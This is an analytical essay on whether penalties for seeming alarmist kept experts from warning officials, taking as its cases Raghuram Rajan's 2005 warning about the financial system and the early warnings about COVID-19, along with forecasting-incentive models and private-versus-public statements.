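The economists who warned about the financial system before 2008 had no record of tested forecasts, so colleagues judged them by how convincing they sounded and what sort of people they seemed to be. If the economists penalized for dissenting were right more often than their critics, the penalties deprived officials of good forecasts. This is hard to judge after the crisis, because journalists went back to find only the people who had predicted it.

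### Rajan's argument in 2005

Raghuram Rajan is the best-known of these economists. In August 2005, when he was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, he spoke at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. That year's event honoured Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve.

Rajan's argument began with how financial managers were paid. In the 1950s and 1960s bank managers earned a largely fixed salary, so they gained little from taking risks and could lose everything if depositors fled. By 2005 savers had moved much of their money to investment funds, whose managers earned more when returns were high and when the fund was large. Investors rushed into funds that beat the market but were slow to leave those that lagged. A good year therefore helped a manager more than a bad year hurt, which encouraged managers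 to take risks.

The most attractive gambles were those that investors couldn't see. Rajan worried especially about tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose a fund insures lenders against a company's default, collecting $2 million a year with a one in 50 chance each year of having to pay out $150 million. On average the fund loses $1 million a year, but it has about a 90% chance of going five years without a payout, which would make its manager look skilled. Rajan pointed out that insurance companies and pension funds were already selling such guarantees.

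Managers also had a reason to herd, or buy what other managers were buying. A manager who buys shares despite suspecting they are overpriced will do no worse than the others in a crash, but one who stays out may lose clients long before the crash comes. In a boom, managers could take the same hidden risk and feel safe because others were taking it too. Low interest rates made this worse, because an insurer that had promised customers fixed payments might have to gamble to keep its promise.

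Many people thought banks had become safer because they now sold most of their loans to investors. Rajan answered that banks usually kept the riskiest slice, and that measures of how close they were to default had not improved. In the panic of 1998, investors had moved their cash into banks, which lent it to companies that needed it. Rajan warned that this source of help could fail if investors also came to doubt the banks, and that "the inter-bank market could freeze up", as it essentially did two years later. He quoted this passage in *Fault Lines*, from a newspaper account of his paper.

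He gave no date for any of this and claimed only that a meltdown, though still unlikely, had become more likely. The speech as he delivered it, *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan, 2005), described financial markets as "in extremely healthy shape", though he added that excesses tend to build up at such times and named house prices as one concern. His boldest proposal was to make managers keep perhaps 10% of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

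### How the audience answered

Most of the prominent people who responded disagreed with Rajan's paper. Sorrentino's *Rajan, the economist who warned central bankers* lists Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Stanley Fischer, then governor of the Bank of Israel, among the critics, and only Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, as a defender. A Wall Street Journal report reproduced in the blog post *With Us or Against Us* (2009) quotes Summers calling the paper's premise "misguided", and Business Standard's *India envy* quotes him calling it "slightly Luddite". A Luddite is a person who opposes new technology, so the second remark was partly about the kind of economist who would make such an argument.

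Luigi Zingales, who had written a book with Rajan in defence of free markets, told the Journal that people faced with dissent want to "label you and dismiss you". Fed governor Donald Kohn's reply to Rajan (2005), in *Jackson Hole Conference*, supports that complaint in one respect. Kohn said he did not share Rajan's "nostalgia" for the days when banks dominated finance, although Rajan had written that he was not suggesting a return to them.

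Otherwise, Kohn responded to the argument itself. He called the paper interesting and stimulating, and pointed out that investors could each take more risk without making the whole system more fragile. Output and inflation in rich countries had varied much less over the previous 20 years. Share prices had collapsed after 2000 and many companies had defaulted, yet lenders had kept lending. He argued that if herding had grown, prices should have become more volatile, and they hadn't. The rich country that had suffered most from financial trouble was Japan, which still relied on banks.

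These were reasonable points in 2005, although most drew on a period without the kind of crisis Rajan had in mind. The Journal quoted Kohn as saying that central bankers who tried to restrain risk-taking would be "at odds with the tradition of policy excellence" that Greenspan had set. In the full text, Kohn was rejecting a narrower proposal from some analysts, who wanted the Fed to make investors more cautious by saying less about its plans or by aiming at something other than the best outcome for the economy over the next few years.

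Despite the disagreement, the Kansas City Fed's own account, *The Greenspan Era* (Kahn, 2005), includes Rajan's warning and presents his argument before Kohn's. It also quotes Greenspan's remark that "history has not dealt kindly" with what follows long periods in which investors ask for little extra return for taking risks. So officials heard the warning and did not act on it.

In *Fault Lines* Rajan compared himself to "an early Christian" facing an audience of "half-starved lions". He added that years of faculty seminars had given him a thick skin, but that it troubled him that his critics seemed to ignore what was in front of them. His career did not suffer. By 2009 he was advising India's prime minister, and in 2013 he became governor of its central bank. But even an admiring Salon article from 2009 called him a doomsayer in its title, *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun*.

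People inside banks may have faced much harsher penalties. In Lieber's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020), Rajan describes a conference in late 2006 or early 2007 where he asked a group of risk managers whether they were worried. Nobody answered. During the break, one of them told him that he was asking the wrong people, because those who had been worried "were fired."

This is one unnamed man's remark, which Rajan recalled years later. If it was true, even an anonymous survey of the remaining risk managers could not have corrected the distortion, because the worried ones had gone. The calm of those who remained would have reassured the officials who relied on banks to police themselves.

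### How much foresight Rajan claims

Rajan told Lieber, "I don't think I saw anything that they didn't", and said that the facts were in plain sight. He thought the difference was that others trusted the system to take care of the problem, and he credits growing up in India with making him sceptical of systems. In a Hoover Institution interview he attributed the paper partly to "academic perversity", since he was supposed to be celebrating and academics like to disagree.

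In Feldman's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), Rajan said he had thought a crisis centred on the banks was possible, but "never thought that we'd come to the current pass". The popular story credits him with a bolder forecast than he made. The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger*, for example, describes him as having "the last laugh" when the crisis came.

Suppose Rajan was claiming that the chance of a meltdown had risen from 1% a year to 3%. If he was right, the chance of one within three years was about 9%, compared with 3% if nothing had changed. The crisis was therefore about three times as likely if he was right. Someone who had thought his claim as likely true as false should now think it about 75% likely, and someone who had given it a 10% chance should now give it about 25%.

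Three quiet years would have been very weak evidence against Rajan's claim, lowering the first person's belief in it only from 50% to about 48%. Yet Rajan feared that they would badly damage his reputation. He told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Raghuram Rajan*, that he had warned his wife the speech would "either make or break me", and that he would have looked "really stupid" if nothing had happened.

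The details of the crisis support his forecast more than its timing does. He had pointed to insurers that sold guarantees against default, and one such insurer, AIG, needed a government rescue in 2008. He had also said that banks might lose confidence in one another. Someone who predicted a crash in the same year from another cause, such as a collapse of the dollar, would deserve less credit.

Rajan is also forgiving towards the officials who ignored him. He told Walker that warnings of a crisis are "a dime a dozen", and that when 15 people say the sky is about to fall, one of them will almost always be right. A regulator may receive 150 letters accusing banks of misconduct. When one of those banks fails, people will find the letter about it and ask why nobody acted, without looking at the other 149.

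### Warnings that others stopped or softened

Brooksley Born is often listed beside Rajan, but her warning was of a different kind. In 1998 she chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, and wanted to consider rules for derivatives that banks traded privately. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, telephoned her. According to the journalist Richard Katz in Foreign Affairs, he said he had 13 bankers in his office and that if she went ahead she would "cause the worst financial crisis since World War II".

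Greenspan and the Treasury also opposed Born publicly, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation. Born had asked for comments on possible rules and had not predicted a collapse or a date for one, so she has no forecasting record to compare. Summers did make an alarming prediction about such rules, but nobody can test it because Born never got to issue them. He faced no penalty for his warning, perhaps because he was defending what most officials already believed.

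Robert Shiller, a Yale economist, had warned in books and articles about bubbles in shares and housing. In a New York Times column in November 2008, he recalled that he had raised his worries only gently while serving on an economic advisory panel of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which he left in 2004. He said he had felt vulnerable expressing unusual views and feared that people who strayed too far from the consensus would lose their place in the group.

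Shiller's admission is rare direct evidence of an expert understating his views to officials. It is unclear how much the officials missed, because he was making the same points forcefully in public and they could have read his books. But an expert's bestseller looks like showmanship when he is much milder in meetings.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office looked for the same behaviour across the Fund's staff. Its 2011 report on how the Fund had monitored the world economy from 2004 to 2007 blamed groupthink, poor communication between departments, and a widespread belief that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. Staff also described self-censorship. Some thought that strongly contrary views could damage their careers, and that there were limits to how far they could criticise the Fund's largest shareholders, above all the United States. Rajan's speech had little influence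 on the Fund's work, although he was its chief economist.

The evaluators interviewed people after the crisis, when it was more comfortable to remember having been afraid to speak than having been wrong. The report's two explanations, fear of speaking up and shared optimism, also compete to some extent, because economists who shared the optimism had no doubts to suppress. If most economists did, protecting dissenters would have brought out few extra warnings, as Bénabou's account of collective denial would predict.

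### Choosing prophets after the event

In 2009 Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, objected to the common excuse that nobody had seen the crisis coming. He named twelve people who had, including Shiller and Nouriel Roubini. Roubini, a New York University economist, told an IMF audience in September 2006 to expect a housing bust and a deep recession. Sorrentino notes that most of the twelve were outsiders and thinks officials ignored them because they were too unconventional.

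Bezemer listed only people who had explained their reasoning, linked a fall in property prices to a wider recession, made the prediction in public and given some indication of when. Rajan, who gave no timing, is not on the list. These rules exclude vague pessimists and people who only claimed foresight later, but they don't exclude people who predict a crash every year, because Bezemer did not ask how many of their other predictions had failed.

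That omission matters because if 300 economists comment on the economy and each has a 4% chance of predicting a crash in any given year without good grounds, about twelve will appear to have foreseen any crash that comes. Some of Bezemer's twelve went on to make poor forecasts. The investor Peter Schiff predicted very high inflation, which did not arrive in the following decade. Roubini doubted the recovery in share prices that began in March 2009 and continued, with interruptions, for more than ten years.

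Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang tested this more systematically in 2010, using the Wall Street Journal's regular survey of professional forecasters from 2002 to 2005. They counted how often each economist had correctly predicted an extreme outcome, then compared that count with the economist's accuracy across all forecasts. Those who did well on extreme outcomes did worse overall, and the forecaster with the most correct extreme predictions was the least accurate overall.

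Their explanation is that extreme forecasts come disproportionately from people who trust their own evidence too much. Suppose growth averages 3% a year and usually falls within two percentage points of that, following a bell curve. A crash is growth below −1%, which happens in about 228 years out of 10,000. Each year two forecasters see the same evidence about the coming year's growth, and the errors in that evidence are as large as the normal swings in growth. The best guess is then halfway between the evidence and the average. If the evidence points to −2%, a careful forecaster predicts 0.5% and a bold one predicts −2%.

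The careful forecaster's typical error is 1.4 points, compared with 2 points for the bold one. But the bold forecaster predicts 145 of the 228 crashes, while the careful one predicts 14. Anyone who chose advisers based on who had predicted the last crash would almost always pick the bold one, whose typical error is larger.

The forecasters Denrell and Fang studied predicted figures such as interest rates and inflation a few months ahead, in fairly calm years. Rajan's argument about incentives was not a forecast of that kind, so their result is little evidence either way on whether he was a good judge of banks. Their result does weaken any argument based on the list of twelve.

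### Why the consensus misses recessions

Forecasters who stay close to their colleagues also have a poor record, at least on disasters. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The average private forecaster had predicted only a handful of about 150 recessions by the spring of the year before each one. Forecasters usually sensed that something was wrong, but they lowered their forecasts too slowly and still underestimated the fall in output when the recession year was nearly over. Official forecasts were almost identical to private ones.

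Forecasters can miss crashes without any social pressure. The careful forecaster in the example predicted a crash only about 23 times in 10,000 years, because a crash was rarely the most likely outcome. But that can't explain why forecasters were still too optimistic late in a recession, when they had plenty of evidence. An and colleagues also found that forecasters missed strong booms, which suggests the cause was more a general reluctance to move far from the previous forecast than a special fear of sounding gloomy.

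David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 how concern for reputation could produce that reluctance. Suppose half of all forecasters are able and half are guessing, and nobody, including the forecasters, knows which are which. Able ones all see the same evidence, which points the right way 75% of the time. Guessers see the equivalent of a coin toss. One forecaster and then another predicts whether there will be a crash, which has a 50% chance of happening, and employers assume that both report what they see. The table gives the probability employers assign to the second forecaster being able, once they know the outcome.

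| Second forecaster | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 64% | 50% |
| Disagreed with the first | 50% | 17% |

Being wrong along with others doesn't hurt a forecaster's reputation, because able people sometimes make the same mistake. A forecaster who is right alone gains nothing, since the disagreement shows that at least one of the two was guessing. Suppose one forecaster has said there will be no crash, a second sees signs of one, and each is equally likely to be right. The employer's belief that the second forecaster is able will average 33% if the second speaks up and 57% if the second agrees with the first. So the second agrees, and officials hear two forecasts of no crash even though the evidence was evenly divided.

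John Maynard Keynes had similarly observed in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Rajan described fund managers who had the same excuse, since they could blame the general crash and find a job at another fund. The result depends on able people tending to make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, two forecasters who are wrong together both look bad.

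Scharfstein and Stein's forecasters have as much reason to hide good news as bad, but Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik found a career penalty for pessimism among stock market analysts, who predict companies' profits. Their 2003 study covered forecasts from 1983 to 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their colleagues did better. Optimism counted for more, and accuracy for less, during the boom of the late 1990s and when the analyst's employer was helping the company being forecast to sell its shares.

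Analysts' employers have a commercial reason to like good news, since companies prefer to hire banks that speak well of them. A central bank has no such customers. The closest parallel is probably the IMF, where staff hesitated to criticise the governments that owned it. The study also doesn't measure how well the pessimists would have predicted a general crash.

### When a worse forecaster gives better warnings

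A forecaster with a poor average record can still give useful warnings, because officials lose far more from an unannounced crash than from a false alarm. With the earlier values, a benefit of 20 for a true warning and a loss of 1 for a false one, a warning is worth giving once the chance of a crash reaches about 5%. In the table, the bold and careful forecasters warn only if they predict growth below −1%, except in the last row, where the careful forecaster warns whenever the chance of a crash is at least 5%.

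| Forecaster | Warnings in 10,000 years | Correct warnings | Crashes missed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, warns on best guess | 786 | 145 | 83 | 2,259 |
| Careful, warns on best guess | 23 | 14 | 214 | 271 |
| Careful, warns at a 5% chance | 1,230 | 172 | 56 | 2,382 |

More than four in five of the bold forecaster's warnings are wrong, and the bold forecaster has a larger average error than the careful one. But the bold forecaster is about eight times as useful to officials as a careful one who gives only a best guess of growth. The careful forecaster does best of all when officials ask how likely a crash is. Much of the apparent advantage of mavericks may therefore come from officials asking everyone else what growth will be instead.

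This result depends on false alarms doing little harm. If each one counts as a loss of 8, perhaps because people stop listening, the bold forecaster's warnings produce a net loss of 2,228. A careful forecaster who then warned only when the risk reached about 29% would give about 118 warnings, of which 49 would be right, and would still be useful.

Rajan's warning, like the last row in the table, described a low probability of a very large loss, and he gave reasons that others could check. But he never said how low the probability was. Doing nothing would be sensible if "still small" meant one chance in 1,000 but not if it meant one in 20, so two officials could have agreed with every word of the speech and still disagreed about whether to act.

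## Whether fear of seeming alarmist delayed the warnings about COVID-19

Infectious disease experts had warned for years that a pandemic was coming, but many of them played down COVID-19 in the two months when a warning would have helped most. Some may have privately expected a disaster but kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist, while others may not have expected one. Protecting experts from ridicule would have brought earlier warnings only from the first group, so the benefit would have depended on how large that group was.

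### The reprimands in Wuhan

Health officials in Wuhan knew about the outbreak before the doctors who became famous for warning of it. On 27 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a hospital doctor, reported three cases of unexplained pneumonia through the usual channels. On the afternoon of 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals an internal notice asking them to report similar cases.

About an hour later Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a laboratory report with the words "SARS coronavirus". She told a magazine that she phoned two hospital offices, circled the words in red, and sent a picture to a former classmate and to the doctors in her department. The interview survives in English in Science Integrity Digest's *Dr. Ai Fen, the Wuhan Whistle* (2020).

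The picture reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who passed it on to his old classmates at 5.43 that evening. An hour later he added that laboratories were still working out which coronavirus it was. According to state investigators' findings published by Xinhua (2020), he asked the group to have their families take care but not to spread the message. He meant the warning for friends, but screenshots of his messages spread widely.

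The penalties came within days. On 2 January a hospital manager accused Ai of spreading rumours and ordered her to tell her 200 staff, by word of mouth, to say nothing about the pneumonia, even to their spouses. On 3 January police had Li sign a letter that called his statement about SARS untrue. They threatened to punish him if he was "stubborn" (as translated by Human Rights in China), and he wrote that he understood.

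Li caught the virus and died on 7 February. On 19 March the investigators found that he had not meant to disturb public order and that the reprimand was improper. The police withdrew it, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers, as Cui (2020) reports in *Probe finds reprimand of doctor inappropriate*. But the investigators also faulted Li for passing on unverified information that was partly wrong, because the virus was related to SARS but was not SARS. Few early warnings could meet a standard that requires information to be verified and fully correct. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) notes that the investigators said little more about the police's conduct, while Xinhua attacked "hostile forces" for portraying Li as a hero who opposed the system.

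The reprimands held back doctors' growing evidence that the virus passed from person to person, not news of the cluster itself, which the health commission already knew about. Ai worked out that the virus was spreading this way in January, when cases kept rising after the seafood market linked to the first patients had closed. After one of her nurses fell ill, hospital managers told staff to change "viral pneumonia?" in the report to "scattered infection". Ai's doctors wore protective gowns under their white coats because the hospital thought visible ones would cause panic.

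The day before the city locked down on 23 January, a friend in a government department asked Ai how bad things were. She asked whether he wanted to know privately or officially. He said privately, so she told him that her department had seen 1,523 patients on 21 January, three times the usual number, and that 655 had a fever. She would presumably have answered an official enquiry differently. Ai was clearly withholding what she believed, but because she had been ordered to and threatened with punishment, not because she was embarrassed.

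By 9 March four of the hospital's medical staff had died, and the press reported that more than 200 had caught the virus. Ai thought the emergency and respiratory departments had suffered less than others because their staff knew to protect themselves. She said she regretted obeying. Censors soon removed her interview from the magazine's website, and the issue disappeared from newsstands (RSF's *Whistleblowing doctor missing after criticizing Beijing's coronavirus censorship*, 2020).

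Silence in Wuhan also misled experts elsewhere. On 31 December the city's health commission said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people, and China did not confirm this spread until 20 January. A foreign expert who relied on those statements could play down the danger in good faith for three weeks.

### What American experts believed

Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, is one expert who changed his mind. On 5 January he said he didn't expect a pandemic (The Week's *How some experts' coronavirus denialism likely fueled its worldwide spread*). He later told MinnPost (2021) that he had started with a "built-in bias" that anything other than influenza was good news. People with SARS or MERS, the two earlier coronavirus diseases he had worked on, became infectious only on the fifth or sixth day of illness, so hospitals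 could isolate them in time.

Michael Osterholm took time to recognise the danger of COVID-19, but he then warned people quickly despite the social penalty. By late January 2020 he could see that the new virus spread easily, and his centre was telling people to get ready (MPR News' *Michael Osterholm's battle against the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2025). He urged the mask maker 3M to increase production, and fellow experts criticised him. On 10 March he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that hundreds of thousands of Americans could die. Five years later, in FOX 9's *Dr. Michael Osterholm reflects on COVID-19 outbreak*, he recalled that many colleagues had thought this inappropriate, "if not irresponsible".

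Others kept reassuring people for longer. On 24 January William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine, called the risk to Americans "trivial". On 2 March the vaccine developer Paul Offit said on television that he couldn't imagine the virus doing even a tenth of the damage that flu does every year. If they had only feared looking alarmist, they could have said nothing. They volunteered predictions that would embarrass them if wrong, which suggests that they believed them.

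KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late* collected the views of more than a dozen experts in December 2020. Only one, Céline Gounder, an adviser to President-elect Biden, said that experts had hesitated "for fear of seeming alarmist", and she was describing colleagues, not herself. Nicole Lurie, a former federal preparedness official, blamed wishful thinking and denial. Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor who admits that he underestimated the virus, said there had been "a lot of fire alarms with no fire", so people ignored this one. The epidemiologist Mark Wilson warned that people stop listening to anyone who cries wolf too often.

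In these explanations, false alarms relate to three different terms of the earlier formula for when to speak. In Gostin's explanation, they lowered p, the probability that experts gave to a disaster. In Wilson's, they raised C, the public harm of another false alarm. Gounder's colleagues feared K, the personal penalty. All three lead to silence, but only the last is a distortion that protecting experts from ridicule would remove.

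Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, told KFF that in January it had been "a reasonable assumption" to expect something like SARS or MERS. He asked what people would have done if officials had tried to close the country over three or four cases. That is a good argument against a January lockdown, but it doesn't apply to telling hospitals to order masks.

### The false alarm of 2009

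The most recent of those warnings to end in public recrimination was about a new strain of swine flu, which appeared in the spring of 2009. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic that June. British officials published a worst-case estimate of 65,000 deaths in the country, and 457 people died there. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten.

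In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained that the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic had wasted money and caused "unjustified scares and fears". The medical journal BMJ reported that some experts who had helped write WHO guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs. Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written a study of the 1976 swine flu campaign, led a review that found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. The critics also had an incomplete count of the dead. Researchers later estimated that about 284,000 people had died worldwide in the pandemic's first year, about 15 times as many as laboratories had confirmed.

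In *Public Health's Single Biggest COVID-19 Risk Communication Failure*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman argues that experts and officials were too quiet in 2020 because of their experience with earlier warnings. They had warned loudly about bird flu, which never became a pandemic, and swine flu, which turned out milder than they had feared. So they gave their next warnings "sotto voce", and kept doing so after it was clear that nobody was listening. Their main message in those weeks was that the local risk was low. This was true at the time, but Sandman points out that no health official would call the risk of flu low in October, just before flu season.

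Sandman gives other reasons for the quiet. He thinks officials mainly worried that the public would panic, and that some feared encouraging hostility to Asian people. He adds that many came to believe their own reassurances, in which case they were no longer hiding anything. He inferred all these motives from public statements, and acknowledges that he had only impressions of what health professionals were saying, not a systematic count.

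Sandman's best evidence is his own remark on 4 February that Fauci and nearly every other expert expected the virus to cause a pandemic (Sandman, 2020). If so, the public was not hearing what experts thought. But "pandemic" describes how widely a disease spreads, not how many people it kills. Someone who expected the virus to spread worldwide and be about as deadly as the 2009 flu could honestly have said in February that ordinary flu was the bigger danger.

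By the summer of 2020, health professionals also faced penalties for speaking of living with the virus. According to Sandman, others often accused them of not caring whether children or old people died. An official who had learned in February to correct for experts' reluctance to alarm people would have been correcting in the wrong direction by July.

### The tests that Seattle couldn't use

Helen Chu was an infectious disease expert in Seattle whose team had been collecting nasal swabs for a flu study. After a local man became the first confirmed American coronavirus case in January, she wanted to test the swabs for the virus but had trouble getting permission, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Las Vegas Sun (2020).

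Officials objected that the people who gave the swabs had not agreed to this use and that the laboratories were not certified for clinical work. In an email of 16 February, an official at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) referred the state's epidemiologist to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could not approve the test without certification. Meanwhile, the CDC's test kits were giving invalid results, and for more than two weeks only five state laboratories could use them.

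On 25 February Chu's team began testing without approval, and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled. Federal officials told Chu to "cease and desist" but partly relented the next day. On 9 March state regulators ordered the team to stop again. Jay Shendure, who led the study, told GeekWire that the team had received "good cooperation" from the authorities and found a way to continue.

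Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone mocked Chu. The state's epidemiologist supported her, and the officials who refused her understood what she wanted to do. Encouraging people to speak up would not have helped, because Chu had already done so.

The delay mattered because the epidemic was growing so fast. The team projected that infections would double every six days without intervention, which would have multiplied them about 25 times in the four weeks between late January and 25 February. The team sequenced the teenager's virus and shared the result immediately. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* describes how social distancing policies and wider testing quickly followed. Officials had been much slower to act on anyone's judgment before the positive test.

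The lack of tests also means that many experts elsewhere in the country had little evidence they could have withheld. The CDC's *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* reports that the systems for tracking respiratory illness detected nothing unusual in the early weeks, even around Seattle, because so many people had flu.

### Forecasters who had no reputation for alarm to fear

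Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, published on the blog Slate Star Codex in April 2020, gives the fullest rival explanation, which is that the scale of the disaster was very hard to predict in mid-February. Alexander pointed out that the best available forecasters had also missed the pandemic. On 20 February, superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock selected for their accuracy, gave only a 3% chance that there would be at least 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. The stock market had reached a record high on 12 February.

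He thought the real mistake was how people responded to a small probability. An expert's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe should have been the headline, and it was reason to cancel large gatherings. Instead, people treated an unproven danger as nonexistent. He thought health agencies had made the same error about masks. They had no large trials showing that masks worked, so they told the public that masks didn't. He first suspected that the agencies were lying to save masks for hospitals, but found that the CDC had given the same advice for ten years.

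Alexander's favourite example is the journalist Kelsey Piper. On 6 February she wrote that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still could, and she told readers to stock up on food, which was the right advice even though her prediction was wrong. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci urged people to prepare in February 2020, as she had in 2014 for Ebola. In 2014 she quoted a forecast of a million cases, and there were about 30,000. Alexander does not count that as an error, since her point was that a million cases might happen.

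The 3% forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. On 20 February there were about 76,000 confirmed cases, nearly all in China, where the outbreak was slowing. Someone could have thought the total very unlikely to pass 200,000 in a month and still expected the virus to spread worldwide by summer.

Stock prices are a better test than public statements, because investors can sell shares without risking ridicule. If fear of ridicule had been the main reason warnings were delayed, investors who saw the danger should have sold long before experts spoke publicly. Stocks did not fall sharply until late February 2020, so the earlier calm was probably sincere. But investors rely partly on experts, so the experts' silence could have misled them too.

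American share prices also plunged before mid-March, the date Alexander gives for the real plunge. They fell by more than 11% in the last week of February, their worst week since 2008. Most American cities and states closed schools and banned large gatherings about two weeks later. Fear of seeming alarmist could explain part of that delay. Infections doubling every six days would have grown fivefold in two weeks.

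Alexander's explanation and fear of ridicule can also work together. With the earlier values of 20 for the benefit of a true warning and 1 for the harm of a false one, an expert who thought a disaster 3% likely would have been right to say nothing, even without a penalty. An expert who thought it 10% likely should have spoken, but a personal penalty of just over 1 would have been enough to keep them quiet. Alexander complains that journalists mocked people who raised the alarm. At 10%, an expert waiting for proof and one afraid of mockery would both have stayed quiet, so nobody could have told from their silence which reason they had.

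### Whether ridicule silenced the people who were right

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, blamed himself for being "so afraid of the jeers of the enlightened" that he failed to warn his friends properly. A friend emailed him on 4 February to ask about the virus. He replied two minutes later that ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the virus was worth watching. By late March, both of the friend's parents had COVID-19.

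What Aaronson wrote at the time doesn't quite support his confession. The email was private, so he had little reason to fear ridicule, and he says he hadn't thought about the subject before. By mid-to-late February he accepted that millions of people might die, and he said so on Facebook, but he took a few more weeks to feel that this was an emergency. He seems to have been slow to believe the threat and act on it, but not especially slow to speak about it.

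Two of his readers gave better examples. One suggested at a faculty lunch in mid-February that the American Physical Society should cancel its March meeting. Several people laughed, and the head of department accused the reader of "fear-mongering". The society cancelled the meeting about two weeks later, just before it was due to start. The other reader calculated on 9 March that if everyone in the United States caught the virus and 1% died, about 3 million people would die. The reader thought this sounded crazy, decided to "chicken out by two orders of magnitude" and posted a forecast of 30,000.

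Aaronson concluded that people should have listened to the technologists and contrarians whom others sneered at. The computer scientist Boaz Barak checked this on his blog, Windows on Theory, by comparing tweets from 1 January to 14 February 2020. He chose an institute at Imperial College London to represent the experts and the economist Robin Hanson, who was on Aaronson's list, to represent the outsiders. He also looked at Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had written that people were better off trusting alarmists on Twitter than health officials.

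Imperial was tweeting about the outbreak before 20 January. Barak found nothing about it from Hanson or Douthat in that period. On 25 January Imperial estimated that each infected person passed the virus to an average of 2.6 others, and by mid-February it had published estimates of the death rate. Hanson realised in early February that the virus would spread widely, but until 13 February Barak found nothing in his tweets that the experts had not already provided. On 14 February Hanson proposed infecting volunteers deliberately. By then, Douthat had not mentioned the virus.

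Barak's comparison is small, and he left the conclusions to his readers. He ran out of time to include more people and continue until March, as he had planned, so he stopped just before the weeks in which officials' reassurances proved most wrong. The institute published its estimates almost as soon as it made them, so its record can't show what more cautious experts were keeping to themselves. But it does show that officials could have found the essential facts in January without reading any contrarians.

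Eric Feigl-Ding, an epidemiologist and visiting scientist in Harvard's nutrition department, drew much more attention on the day Imperial published its estimate. He began a series of tweets with "HOLY MOTHER OF GOD" and called the virus "thermonuclear pandemic level bad". He had read a preliminary paper that estimated that each patient infected 3.8 people. He also wrongly claimed that the virus was eight times as infectious as SARS. The Daily Beast's *This Coronavirus ‘Alarmist’ Looks Pretty Good Right Now* gives the equivalent figure for SARS as 2 to 5, so even at 3.8 the new virus would have been at most about twice as infectious.

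Feigl-Ding deleted the false claim, and later the whole thread, which he says he did under enormous pressure from Harvard administrators. Harvard declined to comment. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called him a "charlatan". Lipsitch was himself telling reporters in February that the virus could infect 40% to 70% of the world's people, and he objected to Feigl-Ding's expertise and motives, not to alarm itself. Feigl-Ding also gained a large following, and the governor of New Jersey later praised a call with him. Alexis Madrigal, who had criticised the thread in The Atlantic in January, wrote in March that his article had been "right in the particulars and wrong on the big picture".

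In this case critics had good reason to penalize an error, but the attacks may also have deterred accurate warnings, because a cautious scientist who watched them could easily have concluded that it was safer to say nothing about the virus.

### What private messages reveal

Dated private messages are the best evidence of whether people thought the risk was greater than they said publicly. Some have come out through public records requests, journalists and the people who wrote them.

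| Person | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Ai Fen | January: the virus must be passing between people | Silent until her interview in March |
| Donald Trump | 7 February: deadlier than "even your strenuous flus" | 9 March: pointed out that flu had killed far more Americans |
| Anthony Fauci | 5 February: masks are for people who are infected | The same advice |
| Scott Aaronson | 4 February: flu is a much greater risk | Mid-to-late February: millions might die |
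| Scott Alexander | Mid-February: began to stock up, half-heartedly | Early March: told readers to prepare |

Ai and Trump each knew more than they said, but neither feared looking like an alarmist. Ai had been ordered to keep quiet, and Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he played the virus down to avoid a panic. Trump's remark to Woodward on 7 February, which was recorded like the later conversation, also shows that he knew of the danger by then, regardless of what experts left unsaid on television. Fauci's email to a former health secretary matched what he was telling everyone else. Alexander's delay of about two weeks might have come from embarrassment, but he could just as easily have been unsure.

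A group of doctors and officials exchanged another set of emails under the name "Red Dawn". On 28 January Carter Mecher, a medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, told the group that "any way you cut it, this is going to be bad". Its members included federal health officials, so at least some of the government heard a blunt warning from an insider seven weeks before the country shut down. The public read it only in April, when The New York Times published the emails.

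A survey also casts doubt on the idea that most experts privately knew how serious the outbreak would be. In February 2020, Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich began asking infectious disease modellers for weekly forecasts. The forecasts were pooled, so nobody risked ridicule for an alarming answer, yet in mid-March the modellers still greatly underestimated how many cases the United States would report by the end of the month.

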